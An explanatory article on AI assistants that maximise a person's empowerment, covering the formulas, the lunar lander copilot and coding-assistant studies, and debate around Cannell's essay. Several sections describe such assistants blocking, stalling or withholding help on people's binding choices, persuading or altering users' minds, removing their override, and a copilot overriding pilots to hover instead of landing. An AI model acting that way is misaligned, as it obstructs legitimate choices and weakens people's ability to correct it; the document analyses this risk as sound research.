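# When an assistant that maximises human empowerment conflicts with people's commitments and goals

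## What does it mean for an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent's possible actions can influence the future. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person or a robot. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 as a drive that an artificial creature could follow for its own benefit. Later researchers built empowering assistants, which are AI systems whose objective is wholly or partly the empowerment of the person they serve. Such an assistant does not need to know what the person wants. For example, an empowering robot moves a heavy box out of a doorway because the person can then reach more places, whether or not they planned to go through the doorway.

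The everyday idea behind the mathematics is preparedness. Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 survey, *Empowerment*, begins with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how owning one would change their lives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, gives the examples of sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees, and money in a bank account. Each gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to seek positions that leave them many legal moves.

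### Measuring influence in bits

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the person stands, which doors are open and how much money is in the account. An action is something the agent can do at that moment, and it leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability.

Counting the available actions would give only a crude measure of influence, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used mutual information, which is the amount that one uncertain quantity reveals, on average, about another. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For an action A and a resulting state S, the formula is

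I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a person has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and presses each half the time. If each button always lights its own lamp, the lamp shows which button the person pressed, and the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If each button lights the right lamp nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. If the lamps come on at random, it is 0. It is also 0 if the buttons work perfectly but the person always presses red, because we would know the button without seeing the lamp.

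That last case would make a poor measure of what the person *could* do, so the definition takes a maximum. Empowerment over n steps is the largest mutual information, over all ways of choosing a sequence of n actions, between that sequence and the state n steps later:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here s is the current state and p is a probability distribution over sequences of actions. Communications engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line. The actions correspond to the message and the world to the line. In the 2005 version, the receiver is the agent's own sensor, so influence that the agent can never perceive does not count. Much of the later work, including most of the work on assistants, uses the state of the world as the receiver instead.

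The calculation is simpler when every action has exactly one outcome. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero, and an agent does best by making all the reachable states equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Suppose a person in a long corridor of squares can move left, move right or stay put at each step. From the middle, the nine possible two-step sequences end on only five different squares, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. At a closed end of the corridor, the person can reach only three squares, so it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the corridor continues behind a door in that end wall, an assistant with the key can increase the person's empowerment by 0.74 bits by opening it.

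Klyubin and colleagues did the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze, with five possible actions (moving in four directions or standing still) and five steps. There are 3,125 possible action sequences, but they reach only 11 different squares from the worst position and 46 from the best, so empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Each additional bit means twice as many reachable states.

Empowerment measures the maximum influence an agent could have, which it may never exercise. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent near a cliff. The agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because it values having the option, but it will not jump, because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb.

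### The horizon, the discount factor and effective empowerment

The horizon, n, is the number of steps ahead over which the calculation counts a person's possible futures. Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter of the method, and it changes the results a great deal. At a horizon of one step, a person in a cell with walls one pace away has the same empowerment as a person in an open field. At a horizon of 100 steps, a person in the ten-by-ten maze can get from any square to any other, so every position has the same value, log₂ 100 or about 6.64 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one to another.

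An assistant with a fixed horizon considers one moment and ignores whatever comes after it. Many systems instead use a discount factor, usually written γ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome once for each step into the future. Something ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of something immediate when γ is 0.9, and about 90% when γ is 0.99. A discount factor close to 1 therefore has roughly the same effect as a long horizon, but without a sharp cutoff.

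Discounting is part of the variant that most recent assistants use. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment as a discounted sum of mutual information:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

At each time t, the formula measures how much the person's current action aₜ reveals about a future state s⁺. That state is a random number of steps ahead. The same γ sets how far ahead it tends to be, with values closer to 1 giving more distant states. The formula adds these amounts over all time steps, so an assistant has reason to act now if doing so will give the person more influence later.

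This formula has no maximum. Effective empowerment is the influence a person's actions have given how the person actually behaves, whereas the 2005 measure is the influence they would have if put to the best possible use. The reason for this change is partly practical, since an assistant can observe what people do but not what they would do if they used every action to the full. The person who always presses the red button has an empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of 0, because mutual information can never exceed the unpredictability of the actions.

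Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with the older measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, where the agent with a key has more effective empowerment even if that agent never chooses to leave. Strictly, this example describes the older measure. If the agent would never use the key, none of its actual behaviour leads outside, so the key doesn't increase its effective empowerment.

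### From the agent's own options to somebody else's

Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should choose its actions so as to maximise the empowerment of the human beside it. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot with this objective would stand there. It has reason to do so only when the person is close enough to the beam to pass it. The robot would also avoid crowding the person, since its body partly blocks their movement at close quarters. No one has to define "help" or "harm" in words, but the robot does need a working model of what the person can do and perceive, which the researchers admit is not trivial to supply.

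Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made the idea into a training signal. They worked in reinforcement learning, the method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible, and they added a term to the reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c · (the person's empowerment)

The ordinary part covers general requirements such as not bumping into things, and the weight c sets how much empowerment counts. In the team's example, a robot controls four doors. It gains by opening B and C, but would gain nothing more from opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The team also tried a simplified version with people playing a simulated lunar lander.

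Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, later applied the approach to language models by training assistants that suggest code to a programmer. Their reasoning follows from the effective measure. When a programmer types routine code, each keystroke is predictable and so carries little information about where the program is going. The assistant should therefore write the routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To find the stopping point, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of text was in programs that people had written, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The sample is small and the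 threshold only roughly approximates the mathematical quantity, but the result shows that the objective can be used outside mazes.

### The alternative: working out what the person wants

The more common way to build an assistant is goal inference, which means estimating what a person wants from what they do or say and then helping with that. Its best-known formal version is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and has to learn which one is correct by watching the human. Both players gain when the robot understands the reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

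After each human action, the robot revises its belief about the person's objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how it should do so depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done under each of the other possible objectives. A robot that is wrong about how people act will therefore draw false conclusions from what they do.

An empowering assistant skips this inference. Ellis and colleagues describe this approach as a special case of an assistance game, with the person's empowerment in place of the unknown reward. Its advocates give three reasons for the substitution.

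The first reason is that goals are hard to infer. People pursue their aims clumsily, and as Myers and colleagues note, they may not know what those aims are. How strong this reason is depends on how good inference has become. The number of possible goals is a weaker objection than it was, because early assistance games had about ten possible rewards or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with an environment that has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

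The second reason is that goals change, which better computation does less to address. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games presuppose a true utility function (a fixed scale of how good each outcome is for the person) that a robot could in principle identify. They think human goals shift and observation cannot determine them. They also argue that the 2005 measure has no clear connection to attaining goals, and replace it with their own measure, individual power.

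The third reason is that a wrong guess can do harm. Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for the person to move, and heading for a goal that the assistant could not see. The assistant could move the blocks. When it used goal inference with just two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person succeeded in every trial and took 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50% when every square was a candidate, and to 55% when the true goal was missing from the two candidates. With the empowering assistant, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps. The inferring assistant failed because it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further information about the goal. A human being would presumably have complained, so the experiment exaggerates how permanent such an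 error is. But it does show that an assistant with a mistaken idea of the goal can prevent the person from reaching it, rather than just slow them down.

Myers and colleagues found something similar in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, again with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with their empowering assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred the reward.

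They also proved a link between empowerment and reward. Suppose the person pursues some reward imperfectly, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Then, for a discount factor close enough to 1, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward the person obtains, and this bound rises with empowerment. The proof assumes that the rewards a person might have are spread evenly over all states, so the bound applies to an average over everything somebody could want, and a person with one definite wish may get much less. It also assumes that the person can reach every state given unlimited time, which is hard to reconcile with choices that nobody can undo.

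### Cannell's convergence argument

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the boldest case for empowerment. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue much the same means. Whatever someone wants to achieve in the long run, it helps to be alive, healthy, rich, knowledgeable and influential. Cannell argues that as the planning horizon lengthens, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on a single path, and that empowerment measures progress along it. If so, an AI that serves people's long-term interests doesn't need a detailed model of their values because, as Cannell puts it, "It simply needs to empower us."

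Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to drift, so an AI that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting damage. On the engineering side, a powerful AI will probably learn to estimate its own empowerment anyway, and a helpful one would estimate other people's in the same way.

The argument is persuasive about means, since two people who disagree about how to live may both be glad of an extra year of health. It is weaker about what happens when people use those means for their ends, as Cannell partly concedes with the "almost" in the title. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell grants that a pure empowerment maximiser would always keep the $100 and never spend it on a nice meal, and suggests that an AI should learn people's values directly for such short-term matters. Salge and colleagues had stated the general limitation years earlier.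 An empowerment maximiser will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment prefers whatever leaves them the widest range of possible futures. People often want to narrow that range, as when they marry, spend their savings or finish a piece of work. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant to obstruct that decision, but the objective gives it a reason to.

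## Why does a binding choice lower a person's measured empowerment?

A binding choice removes later options and is hard or impossible to undo. The empowerment formula counts the futures a person could bring about, so the score falls with each option the choice closes. Nothing offsets this loss, because the formula has no term for the future the person does bring about.

An empowerment-maximising system scores each state by how much a person in it could influence what happens next, then acts to reach the next state with the highest score. *Keep Your Options Open* likewise treats empowerment as a utility attached to each state. The calculation does not include a person's reasons for moving from one state to another. If someone moves from a state with 3 bits of empowerment to a state with 1 bit, the system records a loss of 2 bits, whether the person made a mistake or got what they wanted.

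Agents that maximise their own empowerment also tend to hold options without using them. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with agents that seek variety in what they actually do, and found that the empowerment maximisers tended to settle into predictable behaviour. An earlier version, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), describes them as moving to the most empowered state within reach and staying there with high probability. In a plain room that state is the middle, where the agent stays close to many places but visits few of them. This does no harm if the agent has no other purpose, but an assistant looks after somebody else's options, and that person may have acquired them in order to use them.

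### The house purchase

Suppose a person with some savings can reach eight distinguishable futures, including buying a house, starting a business, going back to university and moving abroad. If every action has one certain outcome, the person's empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. After they buy the house, the money is gone and two futures remain, living in the house or renting it out, so empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the assistant instead blocks the purchase, seven futures remain, so empowerment is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

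| What happens | Futures still open | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The person could buy the house but doesn't | 8 | 3 bits |
| The assistant makes the purchase impossible | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| The person buys the house | 2 | 1 bit |

The purchase lowers the person's measured empowerment by 2 bits, while removing the option lowers it by only 0.19 bits. An assistant that maximises this measure scores highest when the option exists and the person never uses it. If the person is likely to use it, the assistant scores higher by removing it.

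The assistant has a reason to block the purchase even when it predicts that the person probably won't go ahead. If it leaves the option open and the person buys with probability p, expected empowerment after the decision is 3 − 2p bits. When p is more than about 10%, this is less than the 2.81 bits that remain if the assistant blocks the purchase.

The comparisons above all measure the person's empowerment after the decision. An assistant that measured it only just before the decision would have no reason to interfere, because an open option counts in full until the person takes it. The numbers also depend on the horizon, the discount factor and how goals are counted.

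Switching to effective empowerment, which measures the influence people have under their actual behaviour, can make the result worse. Suppose the person has firmly decided to buy. Their next action is predictable, so it carries 0 bits. If the assistant blocks the purchase and the person is then equally likely to choose any of the seven other futures, their next choice carries 2.81 bits. Blocking therefore counts as a gain, whereas the older measure counted it as a small loss. The gain disappears if the person has an equally firm second choice.

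Whether a real assistant would behave like this depends on how its designers approximate the measure. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built completes whatever code is predictable. An assistant with the same rule would fill in the mortgage forms for a determined buyer, even if the purchase left the buyer with fewer options, because the rule depends only on how predictable the next piece of text is.

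### What four kinds of choice take away

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this conflict perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and says it arises when pursuing one goal limits a person's capacity to pursue others. Many ordinary decisions fit that description, but they limit people in different ways.

Someone who could marry any of three people or stay single has four possible futures, or 2 bits, and marrying leaves only one, or 0 bits. The family in the Myers paper that has a child and gives up some holidays loses options in the same way. The possibility of divorce counts only if the person could complete it within the time horizon. The marriage itself adds nothing to measured empowerment, except where a couple can do things that a single person can't.

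Money is useful mostly for what people can exchange it for, so spending savings removes options. If $100 would buy any one of 16 things, holding it adds 4 bits of empowerment. Once spent, it adds only whatever the purchase makes possible. Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, gave a more concrete version, saying that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources but not spend them.

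A precommitment device is an arrangement by which people deliberately restrict their own later choices, such as a smoker locking cigarettes in a safe with a timer. Salge and Polani calculate empowerment as if the agent were completely free to act from now on, with no fixed pattern of behaviour. On that assumption, the smoker could already leave the cigarettes alone every evening, so the safe gives no protection and only removes options. Effective empowerment drops the assumption, but the measured loss is then, oddly, greatest for a smoker who is equally likely to give in or resist. That smoker's behaviour is unpredictable, so closing the safe removes one bit, whereas a smoker who gives in every time is predictable and loses nothing.

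Stephen Zhao, also commenting on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, wrote that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences "even if it comes at the cost of our empowerment", and gave this as one reason for not taking up a research project on the subject. Zhao's examples were tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The environmentalists are the more telling example because being unable to walk away is part of what makes their protest work, whereas the tourists put up with being shut in to see the sea floor. Another commenter listed other motives for wanting less power, including wanting other people to have it and fearing that it corrupts.

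Finishing a task can leave a person with nothing left to influence. If they can only stay put, they can reach just one state, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, which is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call such states absorbing states. Their own measure, which rewards variety in the actions an agent takes and the states it visits, also gives absorbing states a value of exactly 0, whatever the agent's policy. Their main example is death, which an agent has good reason to avoid. But a completed jigsaw is also an absorbing state if the simulation stops when the last piece goes in, so success and death get the same score.

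Some of this loss comes from when the modeller chose to stop the model. A novelist who sends off a manuscript can start another one the next day, and a model that included the next day would count that option. The rest of the loss is real, because the novelist can no longer make changes to the book once it is printed.

### The forms resistance can take

The assistant interferes most visibly when it blocks the choice, by cancelling the bank transfer or keeping the door shut. The buyer then has 2.81 bits of empowerment instead of 1.

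Withholding help has the same effect whenever the person can't finish without the assistant, and it is harder to notice because an assistant that does nothing looks neutral. Withholding help isn't always resistance, though. The coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues does no harm when it stops at a real decision, because the programmer can type the next line. But a buyer whose assistant controls the bank account can't pay without it, so the purchase was one of the buyer's eight futures only if the assistant would have carried it out on request.

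Delaying the purchase scores better than blocking it, because all eight futures remain open while it is pending and the person has 3 bits of empowerment. Nothing in the formula limits how long the assistant can stall. Heitzig and Potham show how a different measure can set a limit. A robot that maximises their measure of goal attainment sometimes asks for confirmation before an irreversible step, partly because the order may be a mistake and partly because obeying ends the person's chance to change their mind. But it eventually obeys, because someone who never gets the thing can't attain the goal of having it. In their example, where the person makes a mistake in 10% of steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot asks once.

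They add that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because it takes no account of human mistakes, and that one using the discounted version from the Myers paper would obey right away. This suggests that empowering assistants wouldn't stall, but the example can't settle the matter, because its robot must commit in advance to obeying after some number of confirmations and so can't put the person off indefinitely.

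The assistant scores highest by talking the person out of choosing the house, because the option still exists and the person doesn't use it (the top row of the table). Steiner's core objection was that an AI that aims only to make Steiner powerful is "against me doing those things, because I might spend my power on them", and so it would try to convince Steiner, or alter Steiner's mind, until Steiner wanted only power. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone from one that spends Monday making that person hungrier for power.

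In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell accepts that such an AI could easily increase people's empowerment by steering them with clever words, and expects any changes to be in their long-term interest. Cannell replies to Byrnes that a superhuman AI could produce wealth for people more effectively than it could brainwash them into earning it. This is a fair answer about earning, but it resolves the problem with spending only if wealth becomes so plentiful that no purchase noticeably reduces it. Even then, it doesn't help someone who wants to get married.

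Cannell also replies that an AI that really seeks to empower people would give them power over itself, so they could overrule it. This follows from the formula, since overruling the assistant is one more thing a person can do. But as with the house, the score is highest when people have the override and don't use it. If the assistant expects them to use it to make a binding choice, taking it away can produce a higher score.

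The conflict also arises with less drastic choices. The commenter JenniferRM began with the extreme case of a person who wants to die after living for centuries, and Cannell agreed that an AI optimising solely for that person's empowerment would never favour that choice. JenniferRM pointed out that a maximiser also ranks a slight fall in empowerment below no fall. How strongly it resists a small loss depends on what else is in its objective.

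### Does spending only convert one kind of power into another?

Cannell's best answer to Zhao is that in most examples of spending empowerment, people convert one form of it into another. Spending money on an evening with friends turns financial power into social power. The submarine trip produces knowledge and a good story to tell. By this reasoning, the buyer has exchanged a flexible asset for other advantages, such as a secure address and neighbours who may help out, and measured empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1 only because the example leaves those advantages out.

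The argument is right about many cases, and the example shows how many new possibilities a purchase must open for it to hold. Suppose the purchase opens m new possibilities, each of which the person can combine with either living in the house or letting it. The person then has 2m futures, so m must be at least 4 to match the eight they started with or to beat the seven that remain after blocking. A purchase that opens three new possibilities is still a conversion, but it leaves only six futures, so the assistant would score it below a block.

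People make exchanges like that all the time, because they aren't trying to break even in options. They invite the friends they like, and may gain some influence as a by-product. An assistant that judged the evening by how much social power it produced would have reason to suggest more useful guests. Something can therefore increase a person's empowerment without being what an optimiser of empowerment would choose. Steiner made a similar point that people want status and intelligence for other reasons, and then notice that these are more empowering than their opposites.

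Of the four kinds of choice, conversion is most convincing for savings. It is plausible for marriage, since a couple pools money, skills and relatives. It works for the locked cigarettes only if the model includes the possibility that the smoker might otherwise have smoked them and lost years of health. A finished task may bring a fee or a reputation, but someone who completes a jigsaw alone and tells nobody has converted nothing. Cannell concedes a similar case, an expensive meal eaten at home alone, and adds that such trade-offs will matter less to posthumans, who could have any pleasure for free; people with limited money still face them.

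### The score depends on which futures count as distinct

The new possibilities a binding choice creates count towards empowerment only if the assistant's model contains them as separate states, and the designer decides which states it contains. The measure counts each state equally, so a choice among eight brands of toothpaste measures 3 bits, as does a choice among eight courses a life could take. Four colours of paint for the front door could therefore supply the four new possibilities the buyer needed to offset the loss in measured empowerment.

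Changing the description can reverse the assistant's ranking. Suppose the model also records wall colours, and the owner can choose any of eight whether living in the house or letting it. Buying the house now leads to 16 possible futures. If the horizon is long enough to include the decorating, the person starts with these 16 and the seven others, a total of 23 futures or 4.52 bits. Buying leaves 16 futures, or 4 bits, while blocking the purchase still leaves seven, or 2.81 bits. The assistant now ranks buying well above blocking, although nothing about the house or the person has changed. In general, using an option scores higher than removing it when the option leads to more distinguishable futures than all the alternatives combined.

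The conflict can disappear when a model describes the world in less detail. If the model records only where people are standing, buying a house does not lower the buyer's measured empowerment, because the buyer can still walk to all the same places.

*Keep Your Options Open* avoids part of this difficulty by always defining empowerment through the agent's own sensors and actuators, so a difference the agent can't detect doesn't count. That rule is reasonable for a robot that looks after itself, but an assistant usually works from its own model of the world, which may include differences the person would never notice and miss ones that matter to them a great deal. One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an AI that forces a human to sit in front of a box, encrypts whatever the human does, and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action leads to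 a different universe, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the human can't steer towards a good universe.

Lists of goals have the same weakness. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which distorts the total and leaves it open to manipulation. As an alternative, they consider treating every possible state as a possible goal. This removes the separate list, but the total then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, and they identify that choice of detail as one of the ways a convenient but inaccurate model could be introduced. A designer could try to count only the differences that matter to people, so that a career weighs more than a paint colour. But the designer would then need to know what people care about, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

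## What have experiments with empowering assistants shown about finishing a task?

Landing a spacecraft in a video game ends the round, so it leaves the player with no further options. In 2020 Du and colleagues built an assistant for such a game, and they believed it was the first successful use of empowerment to help real people. At one setting, players landed about twice as often with it as with an ordinary assistant. At settings that gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant kept the craft in the air.

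### The lunar lander study

The game, Lunar Lander, is hard because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude. The player has a main thruster and two side thrusters, and must land the craft between two flags, whose position changes each round. The player gains points for landing there and loses points for crashing, leaving the screen or running out of time.

The assistant was a copilot. It received each of the player's commands and could substitute its own only when it estimated that the player's command was worse than the best available one by more than a fixed margin. It had the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 commands, but no information about the flags.

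The copilot's reward combined an ordinary reward for landing between the flags with the player's empowerment, again weighted by c. Empowerment takes too long to compute while somebody is playing, so the team used a proxy that should rise and fall with it. From each state, the computer simulated 10 flights with random commands and calculated the variance, or spread, of their final positions. A higher variance counted as higher empowerment.

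To choose c, the team tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. Each pilot was a skilled program with a handicap. The percentages below are the share of 100 rounds that ended in a landing, averaged over ten repetitions, with the best copilot for each pilot.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
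| Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The same program without a handicap landed 58.2% of the time. The empowerment term helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the fourth. It gave the most help to the pilot that gave wrong commands. That pilot did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone.

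The team then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed, and the team varied which came first. People landed in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such studies. The study compared the copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either improved on flying alone.

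In a survey, players agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6), though this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that it steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. The ordinary copilot interfered too, sometimes overriding the player and crashing, according to Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' project page.

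### Why the copilot hovered

A higher c generally made the copilot concentrate more on keeping the craft stable. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Du and colleagues report this behaviour but don't give landing rates for it or the value of c at which it began.

The proxy partly explains this. High above the ground, random commands carry the craft in many directions, but close to the landing site many of the simulated flights end in nearly the same place. A conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper made this point and asked whether the proxy gave the copilot an incentive to prevent the landing.

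Landing also ends the round, and with it the empowerment bonus that a hovering copilot collects at every step. The reward for landing comes only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that landing adds 100 points, running out of time subtracts 100, and each of 1,000 steps in the air adds 10c points. Without discounting, a copilot that lands at once gets 100 points, and one that hovers until time runs out gets 10,000c − 100. When c is 0.001, hovering scores −90, far below landing. When c is above 0.02, hovering scores higher than landing, even though the formula still includes the reward for landing.

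The variance proxy is a rough substitute for empowerment. If a person can reach only two points 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 and empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach 11 points spaced evenly along one metre, the variance is 0.1 but empowerment is about 3.46 bits. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving anyone more control. The same reviewer asked what a wheelchair that used this proxy would do at a busy road, since jaywalking has many possible outcomes and a pedestrian crossing has hardly more than one. Another reviewer thought that calling the method an application of empowerment was too strong.

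On landing, however, the variance and the empowerment are both 0 if the model stops at touchdown, because the person can reach only one state from there. A copilot that calculated empowerment exactly would therefore also have a reason to stay in the air if c were large enough.

### A bad setting or a bad objective?

Stephen Zhao, in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, cited the hovering as experimental support for the objection that people sometimes want to make commitments that reduce their empowerment. The player wants to land, but the copilot prevents it because landing reduces the player's empowerment. Zhao concluded that human empowerment is not safe to maximise.

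Cannell replied that this was a matter of tuning. The copilot helped at some settings and not at others, as happens with nearly every machine-learning system. Cannell also attributed the hovering to the game's short horizon and doubted that its results carry over to the real world. Zhao answered that empowerment was supposed to be attractive because an AI could safely maximise it, but the copilot showed that too much of it does harm.

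Cannell is right that the experiment succeeded at the chosen setting, and almost any reward with two parts will fail if one part far outweighs the other. But the high settings of c still matter because they come closest to testing what Zhao was worried about. As c rises, the reward for landing counts for less and the copilot gets closer to purely maximising empowerment.

The way the team found the good value of c also weakens Cannell's reply. They knew that every player wanted to land, so they could run hundreds of rounds at each value and count the landings. Someone tuning an assistant that manages a person's savings can't count successes this way unless they already know which purchases the person would be glad to have made. The right value of c may also differ from one decision to the next.

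At the good setting, the copilot's reward included the landing as well as empowerment. The reviewer who asked about hovering pointed out that the copilot could also try to infer the flags' position from the player's last 20 commands. The improvement from 17% to 33% therefore shows that empowerment can help when added to a reward that already includes the task.

Zhao's evidence is also limited, since it comes from one game and uses a crude proxy. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a second case, a maze experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant that looked only a short way ahead blocked the path of the agent it was helping. Together, the two cases support the narrower claim that an empowerment term can obstruct a task when nothing else in the objective outweighs it. How often that would happen with a realistic assistant is unknown.

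### The coding assistant

The coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues, which completes predictable text and stops at real decisions, gave people no such trouble.

To make training examples, the team cut existing programs at random points and kept the longest stretch of the following text whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the language model that estimates the probabilities gives the rest of a line 83% and the first word of the next line 30%. Together they have a probability of about 25%, so with a threshold of 80% the suggestion stops at the end of the line. The method is meant for text that people have written, but the 4,138 training programs came from Gemma-3-27B, a language model that stood in for a human programmer.

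In the first tests, on 554 competition problems, a language model also played the programmer. In each round the assistant proposed some text, and the simulated programmer accepted it, rejected it or declared the program finished. If the program wasn't finished, the programmer then wrote up to ten tokens (words or parts of words). With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and the small Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems after empowerment training and 7.0% with the best alternative. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

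The advantage was not always so clear. When Qwen3-8B assisted the larger Llama model, the pair solved 21.8% of problems after empowerment training, against 19.8% for an untrained version that could suggest at most ten tokens at a time, a gap within the margin of error. Ellis and colleagues reported an average improvement of 192% over one type of trained assistant in their original abstract, but left that figure out of the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

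The human study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the same Llama-3.1-8B model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

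| | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred the trained assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the untrained one, but people accepted a larger share of them. Each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the untrained one. Most people therefore preferred the assistant that contributed less text, which fits the idea that it should leave the decisions to them. People also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few participants this could easily be chance.

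The comparison can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from other effects of the training, or from the effect of shorter suggestions. A preference also doesn't show that people had more influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that users approved more of interactions with more potential to disempower them. The lower number of deletions is better evidence, because it measures what people did with the text.

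### Why no conflict appeared

The programmers decided when to stop. They could accept a suggestion, reject it, or ignore it and run their tests, and the assistant could not keep a program open. The lander's copilot could replace the player's command with its own, so it acted on its preference for staying in the air, whereas a coding assistant with the same preference could only have made suggestions.

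The training rule also gave the assistant no such preference. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 in their version of effective empowerment, so it measures only the immediate effect of the programmer's next token and ignores the options that disappear when the program is finished. An assistant that maximised the programmer's influence over a long future would count those lost options, and would have a reason to propose one more feature.

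Even the estimate of the immediate effect is approximate. An action's influence can't exceed its unpredictability, so the team used unpredictability as an upper bound and estimated it from a single example of text. Predictable text is therefore low in empowerment, but unpredictable text may be too. For example, a programmer's choice between two variable names can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

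The two assistants also learned in different ways. The copilot tried out commands and repeated whatever earned more reward, which is how it could discover hovering. The coding assistant learned to reproduce selected stretches of existing programs, without searching for ways to increase a score. Those stretches included the last line of a program when it was predictable, so the assistant learned to help people finish.

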